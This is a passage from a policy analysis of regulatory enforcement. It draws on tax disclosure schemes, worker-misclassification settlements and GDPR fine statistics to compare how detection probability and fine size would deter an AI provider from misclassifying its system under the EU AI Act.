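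She surveyed German tax offices to find out whether voluntary disclosures save them work. About 60% of those that replied said a disclosure took much less work than a case they had detected themselves, and most of those that gave a figure estimated a reduction of more than 80%. About 16% said disclosures made more work because somebody had to check them. She estimated that assessing a disclosure took about six and a half working days and cost €2,620, while a detected case took 56 days and cost €22,400. A typical disclosure brought in €38,000 to €51,000. These averages are based on 18 replies.

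Germany's figures also suggest that the risk of detection moved people to confess. Disclosures surged after the government began buying data from former bank employees in February 2010, although it had not made its terms more generous. People who confessed at that time paid interest but no fine. A 2011 law then made the terms stricter, adding a 5% surcharge where the evaded tax exceeded €50,000.

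### Colombia after the Panama Papers

A leak can raise the detection probability without any action by the government. In April 2016, journalists began publishing stories from the Panama Papers, the files of a law firm in Panama that set up offshore companies. In May they released a searchable list of names. Colombia was already running a disclosure scheme, which lasted from 2015 to 2017 and charged 10% of the disclosed wealth in the first year, 11.5% in the second and 13% in the third.

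*Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2021) matched the leaked names with Colombian tax records. Its online appendix shows that about 41% of the richest 0.01% of taxpayers used the disclosure scheme, with disclosed wealth counted in the ranking. Of the 1,085 people in the sample whom the leak named, 40% used it. Some of the others may have had nothing to disclose, since owning an offshore company is legal.

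First-time disclosures rose sharply in 2017, when the reduced fine s was highest. The formula predicts this rise. The fine had increased by only three percentage points since 2015, while the leak had raised p, Colombia had announced and signed an agreement to exchange tax information with Panama, and a December 2016 law had raised F by introducing prison for tax evasion. However, 2017 was also the last year of the scheme, and a deadline on its own brings people forward, so the effects of these causes cannot be separated using yearly totals.

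Measures of the immediate response to the Panama Papers leak differ widely. *How the Panama Papers spooked Colombia’s elite to own up about their wealth*, an article by ICIJ, the consortium of journalists that published the files, reports that the leak "induced a ninefold increase" in what taxpayers disclosed. But Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha's samples contained 1,777 first-time disclosers in 2015 and 2,074 in 2016, an increase of only about a sixth. The ninefold figure may describe the people the leak exposed, whose own risk had jumped, while most other evaders waited.

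Disclosure also changed how much tax people paid afterwards. Those who disclosed in 2015 went on to report about 50% more net wealth and roughly 14% more taxable income than taxpayers who never used the scheme. These continuing reports matter more than the one-off charge to an authority that wants lasting compliance.

### Employers who misclassify workers

The closest American parallel to misclassifying an AI system is misclassifying a worker. An employer decides for itself whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. It must withhold income tax for employees and pay half of their Social Security and Medicare taxes, or 7.65% of most wages, but it has neither obligation for contractors. Treating an employee as a contractor therefore saves the employer money every year until someone challenges the classification.

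In September 2011, the IRS opened the Voluntary Classification Settlement Program. Employers that join must treat the workers as employees from then on. They pay 10% of one year's employment tax, calculated at reduced rates, which comes to just over 1% of the workers' pay. They owe no interest or penalties, and the IRS promises not to audit how they classified those workers in the past. To qualify, an employer must have consistently treated the workers as contractors and filed the forms reporting their pay for the previous three years. It cannot join while the IRS is auditing its employment taxes or while the Department of Labor or a state is auditing its classification of the workers.

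For a worker paid $50,000, the settlement costs about $534. Whether the offer is attractive depends on future payroll tax, which costs the employer $3,825 a year, or $15,300 over four years. The table applies the condition for coming forward to this worker under different audit outcomes.

| What the employer pays for the past if an audit finds the misclassification | Amount | Detection probability above which it pays to join |
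|---|---|---|
| A quarter of one year's tax | $1,335 | 95% |
| One year's tax | $5,340 | 77% |
| Three years' tax | $16,020 | 51% |

Since the 1990s, the IRS has offered the settlements in the first two rows to employers already under audit, with the lower amount for those that have an arguable defence. These settlements weaken the voluntary programme, because an employer that waits for the audit may pay only $801 more for past misclassification than one that came forward. A 1978 law excuses an employer from all the back taxes if it had a reasonable basis for its decision, such as a long-standing practice in its industry, and met the other conditions.

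The figures leave out interest, the heavier taxes for employers that deliberately ignore the rules, and workers' claims for unpaid overtime, all of which give employers more reason to fear an audit. They also leave out benefits and the overtime that the employer will have to pay after reclassifying, which make joining less attractive. The settlement binds only the IRS, so an employer that joins could still face claims from its workers or its state. But an employer may recover part of the payroll tax by raising wages more slowly.

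The IRS opened the programme within days of agreeing with the Department of Labor to share information about misclassified workers, so employers were offered leniency just as their risk of detection rose, as holders of offshore accounts had been. As in the offshore case, the number of applications would be a poor measure of the combined effect, because an employer worried about detection can put its contractors on the payroll at the start of a new year without applying.

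The offer is open only to employers that have filed the pay forms, so it is limited to those whose workers the IRS can already see. Employers that pay people without reporting it are less likely to be detected and have more to hide. For a few months in 2013, the IRS also admitted employers that had not filed the forms, but charged them more.

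## Data-protection enforcement in Europe

Firms that misjudge their duties over personal data in the European Union (EU) risk much larger penalties than the few years of back taxes an American employer risks by misclassifying its workers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles information about people in the EU. Each member state has a data protection authority that investigates complaints, orders corrections and imposes fines. Like the AI Act, the GDPR leaves firms to decide whether some of its duties apply, and it has been enforced for more than eight years.

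### Three judgements that firms make

Article 35 requires a firm to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of risks and safeguards, before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The firm decides whether its processing meets that test. The article lists some cases that always do, such as automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal effects, and each national authority publishes a list of others. A bank that scores loan applicants by computer will therefore usually need an assessment, while a bakery with a mailing list will not. A firm does not have to report its conclusion that it needs no assessment. If it carries one out, it keeps the document and has to consult the authority only if a high risk remains despite the safeguards.

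Article 33 covers data breaches, such as a theft of customer records or an email sent to the wrong person. A firm must notify its authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The firm judges this risk itself, often before it knows what an attacker took. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report, so the authority can check its decisions later.

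The GDPR's accountability principle requires a firm to obey the rules and to be able to show that it does. The firm must keep records of what data it uses, why it uses them and who receives them. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt from keeping these records unless their processing is risky, regular or involves sensitive data, so the exemption depends partly on the firm's own view of its risks.

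Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. A firm that skips a required impact assessment, fails to notify a breach or keeps no records can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover. A firm that breaks the basic principles, including accountability, or violates people's rights can be fined up to €20 million or 4%. For each ceiling, the higher of the two amounts applies to firms of every size, whereas the AI Act applies the lower one to small firms. A company with a turnover of €1 million could in theory be fined €10 million for a missing impact assessment, although the authority must keep the fine proportionate.

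### The share of cases that end in a fine

Europe's data protection authorities together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, by the European Commission's count in 2024. noyb, a Vienna-based group that brings privacy complaints and lawsuits, found that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine (*Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, 2025). The figure covers both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves, and is based on data they reported to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which they coordinate.

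The 98.7% of cases without a fine include unfounded complaints and cases that authorities settled or closed with an order to correct. One fine can also cover many complaints about the same company, and a case that began in 2023 may have led to a fine since. Countries may differ in what they count as a case. noyb campaigns for more enforcement, so it has an interest in showing that enforcement is weak. Even so, the low figure would be useful to a firm estimating the likely cost of a complaint, because it can also expect that many violations never lead to one.

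The newest official figures are similar. The EDPB's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action* (2026), lists 2,161 fines in 30 countries, worth €1.16 billion (€1.146 billion in the report's text). If the authorities still received 100,000 complaints that year, they issued about one fine for every 46 complaints.

National averages differ enormously. The table combines noyb's shares for 2018 to 2023 with the fines that the EDPB lists for 2025.

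| Country | Share of cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Fines in 2025 | Total in 2025 | Average fine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 542 | €0.47 million | €870 |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 81 | €0.78 million | €9,700 |
| Greece | 2.65% | 24 | €1.6 million | €66,000 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 4 | €531 million | €133 million |
| Poland | 0.18% | 32 | €15 million | €479,000 |
| France | 0.10% | 84 | €487 million | €5.8 million |

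Ireland imposes far fewer but much larger fines than Slovakia. Ireland and France together accounted for 88% of the total value of the year's fines. The other 28 countries imposed 2,073 fines averaging about €69,000, and a few large cases raised that average.

Ireland's position comes from a rule that a company operating across the EU deals mainly with the authority where it has its main European office. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft have theirs in Ireland. Other authorities can object to a draft decision, and the EDPB settles disputes that remain. noyb says that its two biggest cases against Meta had to go to the EDPB before the Irish authority fined the company a total of almost €1.6 billion. By its own count, noyb's litigation produced €1.69 billion, or nearly 40%, of the €4.29 billion in fines that European authorities imposed up to 2023. Such a large share for one organisation suggests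 that detection depends a good deal on who complains.

Data-protection authorities also differ in their resources. FRA (2024), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, describes growing workloads and uneven staff and funding among them. More money does not automatically bring more fines. According to noyb, the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years to almost €37 million in 2023, when it imposed €1.98 million in fines. Regulators are not meant to recover their budgets through fines, and advice or corrective orders may do more for people than a fine would. But a firm deciding how much to spend on compliance can see fines more easily than advice.

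### What companies have paid

European authorities imposed about €1.2 billion in fines in the year to late January 2026, roughly the same as the year before, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Fines since 2018 totalled €7.1 billion. The survey covers Britain as well as the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It relies on fines that became public, so it may miss some, and the French figures may include fines under other privacy laws.

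The Irish authority imposed the largest fine so far, €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The second largest is Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon in 2021, which a court there upheld in March 2025. The third is the Irish authority's €530 million fine on TikTok in April 2025 for sending data to China. Big technology companies received nine of the ten largest fines.

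Ireland has collected very little of this money. According to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), companies had paid €20 million of the €4.04 billion that the Irish authority had imposed in six years, or about 0.5%. They had paid €582,500 of the €652 million imposed in 2024 and €125,000 of the more than €530 million imposed in 2025. Irish law bars the authority from collecting a fine until a court has confirmed it, and most of the companies had appealed. The authority said none of the fines was uncollectable and that many depended on a WhatsApp case before the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled on WhatsApp's appeal in February 2026. By September, companies had still paid barely €20 million of a total that had risen to about €4.5 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

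The latest large case shows how long a company can delay paying a fine. In September 2026 the Irish authority fined Google €403 million over its use of location data between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Google challenged the fine in court in November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). If Google lost and paid in 2030, it would be paying ten years after the conduct ended. At a discount rate of 8% a year, and with no interest on the fine, €403 million paid in 2030 is worth about €187 million in 2020, so the sanction, F, in the break-even formula would be less than half the announced fine.

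A company outside the EU may never pay a fine imposed there. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial-recognition database from online photographs, has received penalties from several European authorities, but these are hard to enforce because it has no office in the EU. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

### Whether a large maximum is enough

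Supporters of heavy penalties could argue that even an unlikely fine deters firms, because €10 million would ruin most companies. The formula would support this if authorities imposed the maximum. Suppose an impact assessment and the resulting safeguards cost a firm €20,000. With a fine of €10 million, the break-even detection probability, p*, is 0.2%, so hardly any firm would skip the assessment.

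With a more typical fine, however, the result is different. If 1.3% of cases end in a fine, and the fine is €69,000 (the average outside Ireland and France), the expected fine per case is about €900. Even if the authority always ordered the firm to comply, p* would be 96%. This estimate is rough because the averages come from different years and mix trivial cases with serious ones. An authority that finds a serious violation is more likely to impose a fine, and a larger one, but the chance of a fine would have to be about 30%, and the fine about €600,000, to bring p* down to 10%.

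Other costs add to F. People can sue for compensation, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that compensation can cover fear or annoyance if claimants prove they experienced it. Individual awards are likely to be small (the Irish Supreme Court described the prospects as "very, very modest"), but a breach can affect millions of people. The authority may also order a firm to stop using the data, which could cost the firm more than the fine.

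Data-protection staff inside companies do not believe the maximum fine has been enough. In a noyb survey, 74% of them said an authority visiting an average company would find "relevant violations" (*74% of privacy experts see 'relevant violations' at most companies*). These are opinions about other companies as well as their own, and they do not show how serious the violations would be.

Authorities also tend to concentrate on certain violations. CMS, which tracks published fines, reports very few for failing to cooperate with an authority or to appoint a data protection officer, the employee or adviser who oversees a firm's compliance. When a missing risk assessment does lead to a fine, it may be one of several failings. In November 2025 the Croatian authority fined a telecoms company €4.5 million for giving a contractor in Serbia access to the data of 847,862 customers without the required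 contract. The company had also not assessed the risk of the transfer, and other firms cannot tell from the case how large the fine would have been for that failing alone.

Regulators detect violations more easily when the people affected can notice them. The Dutch authority investigated a credit reference agency, and fined it €2.7 million, after consumers complained that businesses had refused them credit or demanded large deposits without mentioning their credit scores. Someone who has to pay a deposit knows that something has happened, but a job applicant rejected by software seldom does.

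### What German companies changed in May 2018

Firms nevertheless changed their behaviour as soon as the GDPR applied, before any authority had imposed a large fine. The best evidence comes from *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024), which uses 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms posted between 2014 and 2021. The GDPR requires these policies, which explain how a firm uses personal data, to be in clear and plain language and to include specific items, such as the legal basis for using the data.

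Inspectors can check the list with little room for dispute, but they may disagree about whether a text is clear. In the researchers' model, an authority with a small budget can check only one of the two requirements, and checking the list is more likely to expose a violation. Firms expect the authority to check the list, so they put more effort into it than the writing.

In the quarter the GDPR took effect, the average privacy policy came to cover more topics and contain much more of the required information. After allowing for fixed differences between firms, Ganglmair and colleagues report that topics increased by 63% and disclosure by 118% (logarithmic changes of about 50% and 80%). Firms that had disclosed little before 2018 more than tripled their disclosure.

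The policies did not become easier to read. They became about 4% harder on a German version of a common readability score, which is based on sentence and word length, and 0.4% easier on a second score. A follow-up, *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2025), applied 33 scores, of which 22 showed a decline and seven an improvement. It also found that fewer than 30% of the policies would meet the minimum score that Texas sets for insurance contracts, adjusted for German.

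The GDPR almost certainly caused the jump in disclosure. The study had no comparison group, since the law applied to all German firms at once, but it compared each firm's policy with that firm's earlier ones, and there was no similar jump when the EU passed the GDPR in 2016. Whether firms acted out of fear of fines is much less certain. They had a fixed deadline, wide publicity and a list of items to copy, and a lawyer's template could satisfy most of it cheaply. Posting a policy online also lets anyone check it, including competitors and campaigners. When compliance is cheap and violations are visible, p* is low and p is high, so the formula predicts compliance even with moderate fines.

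The timing supports the view that the law changed practice before fines did. The disclosures jumped in 2018, the year before the French authority fined Google €50 million, which was the highest fine for a privacy violation at the time, according to noyb. Isabelle Vereecken, who heads the EDPB's secretariat, also recalls that firms worked hardest on compliance around the GDPR's start and in the next few years. The maximum fine may have contributed, because firms had no record of actual fines to compare it with. As that record grows, firms can judge their risk by what authorities usually do instead of by the legal maximum.

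Impact assessments and breach notifications combine both kinds of requirement. An authority can easily see whether a firm has an impact assessment document, but judging whether the firm was right to call its processing low-risk takes an expert and some time. The German results suggest that firms will produce documents more readily than sound judgements. In July 2025, noyb surveyed 510 data protection officers recruited through its social media accounts and newsletter (PPC Land, *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights*). The officers favoured lists of permitted and forbidden practices, according to noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026). Respondents to a campaign group's survey may not be typical, but officers who must apply vague tests have good reason to want lists.

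### Regulators with larger budgets

Each of Germany's 16 states has its own data protection authority. They all enforce the same law, but in 2018 their budgets ranged from about €5 to about €44 per firm. Ganglmair and colleagues used these differences to test whether firms comply better when their regulator can afford to check more.

Budget size made no detectable difference to disclosure, which had already improved everywhere. Readability fell by about 4% in a state with a budget of €5 per firm and by a little over 3% in one with €44. Chance alone could produce a difference like this almost one time in ten, and the second readability score showed no effect. The same analysis links larger budgets throughout the period to slightly less readable policies, and this link is stronger than the gain after 2018. State parliaments do not set budgets at random, so states with better-funded authorities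 may differ in other ways. The researchers read the result as support for their model, but it is weak evidence that more money for regulators improves compliance.

Readability fell by 3.2% among firms in the industries that the British regulator had pursued most before 2018, by 4.8% in industries with a medium level of past enforcement, and by 4.5% in industries it had left alone. The decline therefore did not shrink steadily as past enforcement increased. The comparison assumes that German authorities would watch the same industries as the British regulator.

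### Fines against other companies

noyb asked data protection professionals which measures would persuade their companies' decision-makers to comply better. A fine against their own company would do so, said 67.4%, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. These answers fit the American finding that a fine on one paper mill affects other mills almost as strongly.

However, the survey measures what professionals expect, not what their companies did after a fine. Respondents may also overestimate the effect, since fines on other firms help them argue for a larger budget. Running the American test on GDPR fines would require regular compliance figures for each firm, like the mills' monthly reports, but Gambato and colleagues note that no overall statistics on firms' GDPR compliance exist. The closest substitute in their data is an industry's enforcement record, which had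 a small and uneven effect on privacy policies.

Joint inspections by European authorities do not show whether fining one firm deters others. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle requests to delete personal data, and 764 organisations responded. The EDPB's report describes recurring problems, but to measure deterrence an authority would need to inspect firms chosen at random, then inspect them again after another firm is fined.

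### Reprimands in place of fines

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU. In June 2022 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began a two-year trial in which it mainly issued public reprimands to public bodies, fining them only in the worst cases and by reduced amounts. The regulator argued that a fine on a hospital takes money from patients, who may be the victims of the breach. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the policy. After a review, it decided in December 2024 to continue the policy.

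Unlike the Norwegian and Indian studies, this trial did not use random assignment. The regulator changed its treatment of all public bodies at once, so nobody knows how they would have behaved under the threat of full fines. The number of reported breaches would not show whether the policy worked, because it can rise when security gets worse or when managers report breaches more honestly.

The results would also be weak evidence about companies. A fine on a public body moves money between public accounts, and the managers responsible seldom lose anything. A published reprimand can embarrass them just as much. But a company that profits from a violation keeps the profit if it is only reprimanded. In the American study of paper mills, formal notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

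British fines since 2018 total only about £65 million, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*. The policy on public bodies does not fully explain this low total, since it does not cover private companies. The regulator still fines them, and more than a fifth of the total comes from the £14 million penalty it imposed on the outsourcing company Capita in October 2025 for a breach in which hackers stole millions of people's information.

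### Breaches that firms keep to themselves

European authorities received an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, up 22% from 363. The year's total was about 160,000. The notifications show that many firms report their own failures, but they do not measure how many fail to report.

A firm may have reasons to stay silent about a data breach. Suppose a retailer has had customer data stolen because of poor security. If it notifies the authority, it faces, say, a 10% chance of a €200,000 fine, an expected cost of €20,000. If it stays silent and the authority has a 5% chance of finding out, notifying is cheaper only if the fine for poor security and silence together exceeds €400,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how they learned of the violation, but the GDPR promises no specific discount for notifying, whereas the American policy on environmental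 audits does. Silence is riskier when others know about the breach, for example because the thieves publish the data.

Direct evidence of under-reporting is scarce. When notifications rose only slightly, from 335 to 363 a day, DLA Piper (2025) suggested that organisations were becoming more wary of reporting because it might lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. This was a guess, and it does not fit well with the jump in notifications a year later. That jump does not prove that firms have become more open, since DLA Piper suggests that it may reflect more cyberattacks, media attention and new laws that also require firms to report incidents. An authority could learn more by comparing its notifications with stolen data that criminals have put on sale, or by inspecting the breach records of randomly chosen firms.

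In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that firms report only the data breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, within 96 hours instead of 72, through a single portal for several laws. This proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026. In January 2026 DLA Piper expected the text to change in negotiations between Parliament and the member states, and no final version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

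The argument for requiring firms to notify authorities only of high-risk breaches is that authorities receive more notifications than they can use and would do better to concentrate on serious ones. Firms would also save work on harmless incidents. But the change would give more weight to the judgement that an authority finds hardest to check, the firm's own assessment of risk. Under the present rules, a firm must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high, but it must notify the authority of less serious breaches too. The authority can then disagree with the firm's assessment and order it to tell those people. Under the proposed rules, a firm that wrongly rated a breach as less serious would tell neither the victims nor the authority.

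## What each design would change for an AI provider

German firms changed their privacy policies most where an authority could easily see the result. An AI provider probably also considers what the authority is likely to notice when it classifies its system, and a legislature can change that in several ways. Their effects are easiest to compare for one provider, the small software company from the EU example, which sells a tool for screening job applicants and has a turnover of €10 million.

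Complying costs this company €40,400, and its maximum fine is €300,000. Suppose the company knows its tool is high-risk but has claimed the Article 6(3) exemption. The authority acts only on complaints, so the probability of detection, p, is 3% over the product's four-year life. The authority can prove intent in one case in four and then imposes the maximum fine, so the average sanction, F, is €75,000. The break-even probability, p*, is 35%, and misclassifying costs the company €3,500 on average.

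Each row of the table changes one feature of this regime, except the last, which changes two. A design deters the company if the final column exceeds €40,400. The inputs are assumptions, and other plausible values would change the order.

| Feature | p | Average F | p* | Expected cost of misclassifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 3% | €75,000 | 35% | €3,500 |
| Random checks of one exemption in 20 each year | 15% | €75,000 | 35% | €17,700 |
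| Fine of six times the avoided cost, whatever the intent | 3% | €242,400 | 14% | €8,500 |
| Disclosure window, then checks of one exemption in four each year | 53% | €75,000 | 35% | €61,400 |
| Public register with reasons, used to target checks | 45% | €75,000 | 35% | €52,200 |
| Reports from ten customers | 42% | €75,000 | 35% | €48,400 |
| Auditors that the authority assigns and pays | 68% | €75,000 | 35% | €78,100 |
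| Rewards for whistleblowers | 21% | €274,000 | 13% | €67,500 |
| Two months off the market instead of a fine | 3% | €500,000 | 7% | €16,200 |
| A year without public contracts instead of a fine | 3% | €1 million | 4% | €31,200 |
| Random checks of one in 20 and the sixfold fine | 15% | €242,400 | 14% | €43,300 |

### Random checks and a minimum fine

The second row assumes, as before, that examiners wrongly accept a third of the misclassified systems they check. The authority would have to examine one exemption in seven every year to deter this company through random checks alone. The Norwegian importers broke the rules less often after an audit, which suggests checks correct the firms they reach. But doubling inspections of Gujarat's factories barely improved compliance, as the formula predicts when p stays well below p*. Neither result applies to providers that never registered, because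 the authority would draw its sample from the register.

The EU could introduce random checks with few changes to the law. Article 80 in the European Commission's edition requires "sufficient reason" before an authority evaluates a system, and random selection is unlikely to qualify. But the same article allows "appropriate checks" that use the EU database, so an authority could request the written assessments for a random sample of systems and evaluate those whose assessments look doubtful.

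If the minimum fine F is set at k times the avoided compliance cost c, the cost cancels out of the formula and p* becomes 1/(1 + k). A fine equal to the avoided cost gives 50%, three times gives 25% and nine times gives 10%, for start-ups and multinationals alike. The sixfold fine deters the company in the example only when combined with random checks.

The fine would have to apply regardless of the provider's intent. If the authority had to prove intent and could do so in one case in four, the average multiple would be 1.5 and p* would be 40%. The law would also have to raise the maximum fine for the smallest firms, because it can be lower than their compliance cost.

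American environmental penalties are meant to follow the same principle, but the EPA seldom tried to recover the savings from firms that disclosed. These savings are also harder to calculate for AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or 17% on top of development costs. A fine of six times €400,000 would be €2.4 million, nearly a quarter of this company's turnover. An authority could avoid case-by-case disputes by publishing a standard cost for each type of system.

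*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for India's data-protection law. In its example, complying costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and a sanctioned firm would lose another 1 billion in reputation. Complying is cheaper once the joint probability of a breach, its detection and a sanction exceeds 2.9%, so the book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. This conclusion holds if the regulator imposes the maximum fine. With a tenth of that fine and no reputational loss, the threshold rises to 40%, and European data-protection fines suggest that typical penalties are far below the maximum.

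### A disclosure window with new checks

While p is 3%, even a full pardon would not persuade the company to come forward, because it would have to spend €40,400 on compliance to avoid an expected cost of €3,500. If the authority announced that it would check one exemption in four each year, p would rise to 53% and the company would accept any reduced fine up to about €21,000.

Americans with hidden offshore accounts came forward in similar circumstances in 2009, when the government had just forced a Swiss bank to surrender customers' names. The lesson about timing probably applies to AI providers too. It is more doubtful that they would find the threat credible, because the account holders had seen the government carry out its threat, while a new AI authority would have only its own announcement. Danish letters that stated the odds of an audit suggest that it would help for the authority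 to publish how many systems it will check, and when.

The authority should also charge for disclosure, so that other providers don't misclassify their systems and then wait for the next window to correct them. It should count every classification changed during the window, as well as the applications.

### Registers and customers

The 2026 reform removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the entry for an exempt system. Suppose the EU restored it, and an authority could use these summaries to identify a quarter of the entries as doubtful. If the authority made the same number of checks as in the second row, all within that quarter, it would examine one in five of those systems each year. A misclassified system in that quarter would have a 45% chance of being detected, while one outside it would still have a 3% chance.

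In the researchers' model of inspections in Gujarat, targeted visits cut pollution more than random ones. But the authority would still need some random checks, because entries for two AI systems are harder to compare than two entries for the same chemical, and lawyers would soon learn which reasons the authority doesn't look into.

Customers know what they use the tool for, which the register may not show. If each of ten employers independently had a 5% chance of reporting that it uses the product to reject applicants, the chance of at least one report would be 40%. With 20 employers, it would be 64%. This is the only design in the table under which p rises as a product gains customers. It could also detect a provider that never registered.

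Danish employers report wages so reliably that employees hide almost no wage income. An AI provider's customers would report less reliably, because a high-risk classification also gives them duties as deployers, so they may prefer not to know that a system is high-risk. Their reports would also not be independent if they all followed the same manual from the provider.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is split along the AI supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know their own purposes but not the weaknesses. Placing the whole burden on one party makes that party liable for things it cannot know or control. Providers would learn from customer reports how their systems are used, but an authority should be slow to fine a provider for a use it could not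 have foreseen.

### Auditors and inspectors

Gujarat's pollution scheme improved when researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. If every exempt provider had to undergo one such audit, and the auditors caught two-thirds of the misclassified systems, a fine of about €19,000 would deter the company in the example. Under the old Gujarat scheme, plants chose their own auditors, who reported roughly one particle violation in eight. With auditors that lenient, the fine would have to be about €240,000.

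These figures assume that auditors can judge whether an exemption applies as reliably as they measure smoke, which is unlikely. Yew and colleagues also recommend independent assessment to close what they call the Act's "self-grading loophole", but they note that the Act limits assessment by outside bodies because certifiers have little experience.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) used an early model of AI enforcement to examine how to pay inspectors in regulatory markets. In these markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019, governments license private regulators and AI companies must hire one. In the model, an inspector either invests in good detection or saves the money, and companies see which it chose before they decide whether to develop AI safely.

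Paying inspectors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in this model. When an inspector invests in careful inspection, companies behave safely and there is nobody to catch, so the inspector loses money and stops investing. Companies then return to unsafe development. Bova and colleagues' better scheme, vigilant incentives, pays every inspector and takes the money back if the government finds that they missed an unsafe company. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful inspection if careless inspectors catch nobody, but it has to exceed 1.33 times that cost if they catch half of the unsafe companies, because they would lose their payment less often.

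The Gujarat design, with its guaranteed fee and random rechecks, comes close to this scheme, so the model and the field experiment support each other. But the model requires every company to have an inspector. A provider that has classified itself out of the law would have none, and the government would still need its own way to find what inspectors miss.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can give the authority evidence of the company's intent, which is what it most lacks. Suppose two employees of the software company know that it chose the exemption to avoid the duties, and a reward makes each of them 10% likely to report this with proof. There is then a 19% chance that at least one reports, which would allow the authority to impose the full €300,000. Rewards are the only single change in the table that raises both p and F.

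The best-known case is Bradley Birkenfeld, whose disclosures opened the American campaign against Swiss bank secrecy. The IRS paid him $104 million after he had served a prison sentence for his part in the scheme. Rewards on that scale depend on large penalties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, but only in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Even 30% of the software company's maximum fine would be only €90,000, and the whistleblower's colleagues could easily guess who had reported it. For a frontier developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 30% of the EU maximum would be $180 million. Rewards therefore look most useful for frontier models, where almost all the evidence is inside the company.

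The bounty problem in Bova and colleagues' model should matter less for employees, who learn about violations through their jobs and don't have to invest in finding them. Bova and colleagues also warn that bounties can encourage exaggerated or invented claims, and this does apply to employees.

Proposals in the United States have concentrated on protecting whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Chuck Grassley and five other senators introduced in May 2025, would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI violations or security vulnerabilities. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would have to prove only that they reported in good faith, not that anyone broke the law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that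 the bill already meets most requirements for strong legislation, and they propose amendments to its scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

Protecting employees only after they speak may not persuade anyone to come forward. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* points out that the AI bills would cancel a non-disclosure agreement only once an employee has spoken. Employees often don't know that such an agreement is unenforceable, so it silences them anyway. Under the SEC's rules, by contrast, imposing a silencing agreement is itself a violation. A 2026 Senate amendment listed in the Congressional Record would offer rewards in a related field, through a whistleblower incentive programme for export controls, which cover advanced AI chips.

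### Losing the market instead of paying a fine

If two months off the market would cost the company €500,000 in profit, p* falls to 7%. If it earns €1 million a year from public bodies and would lose those contracts for a year, p* falls to 4%. Both losses exceed the maximum fine because they depend on what the product earns. Neither loss deters the company while p is 3%, but random checks of one in 20 would make either one more than enough to deter it.

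Authorities rarely use measures such as withdrawal or closure. Gujarat's regulator mostly reserved closure for the worst polluters. Withdrawing a hiring tool would also hurt the employers who rely on it. Bova and colleagues considered barring unsafe companies but thought it implausible for well-established firms, citing Microsoft's survival of its antitrust cases. Under Article 80, a provider that corrects its classification on time keeps its product on the market, so the EU would have to change the law to use withdrawal as a punishment.

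Public buyers could act earlier by refusing products that are hard to examine. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a vendor that chooses how auditable to make its system and a customer that chooses how closely to monitor it. The chance that evidence of harm emerges rises with both choices, so the vendor partly controls p. A minimum standard of auditability for public contracts limits how far the vendor can lower p. The standard would work best for products sold mainly to governments and would not affect tools that only private employers buy.

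### Rewards and entry fees

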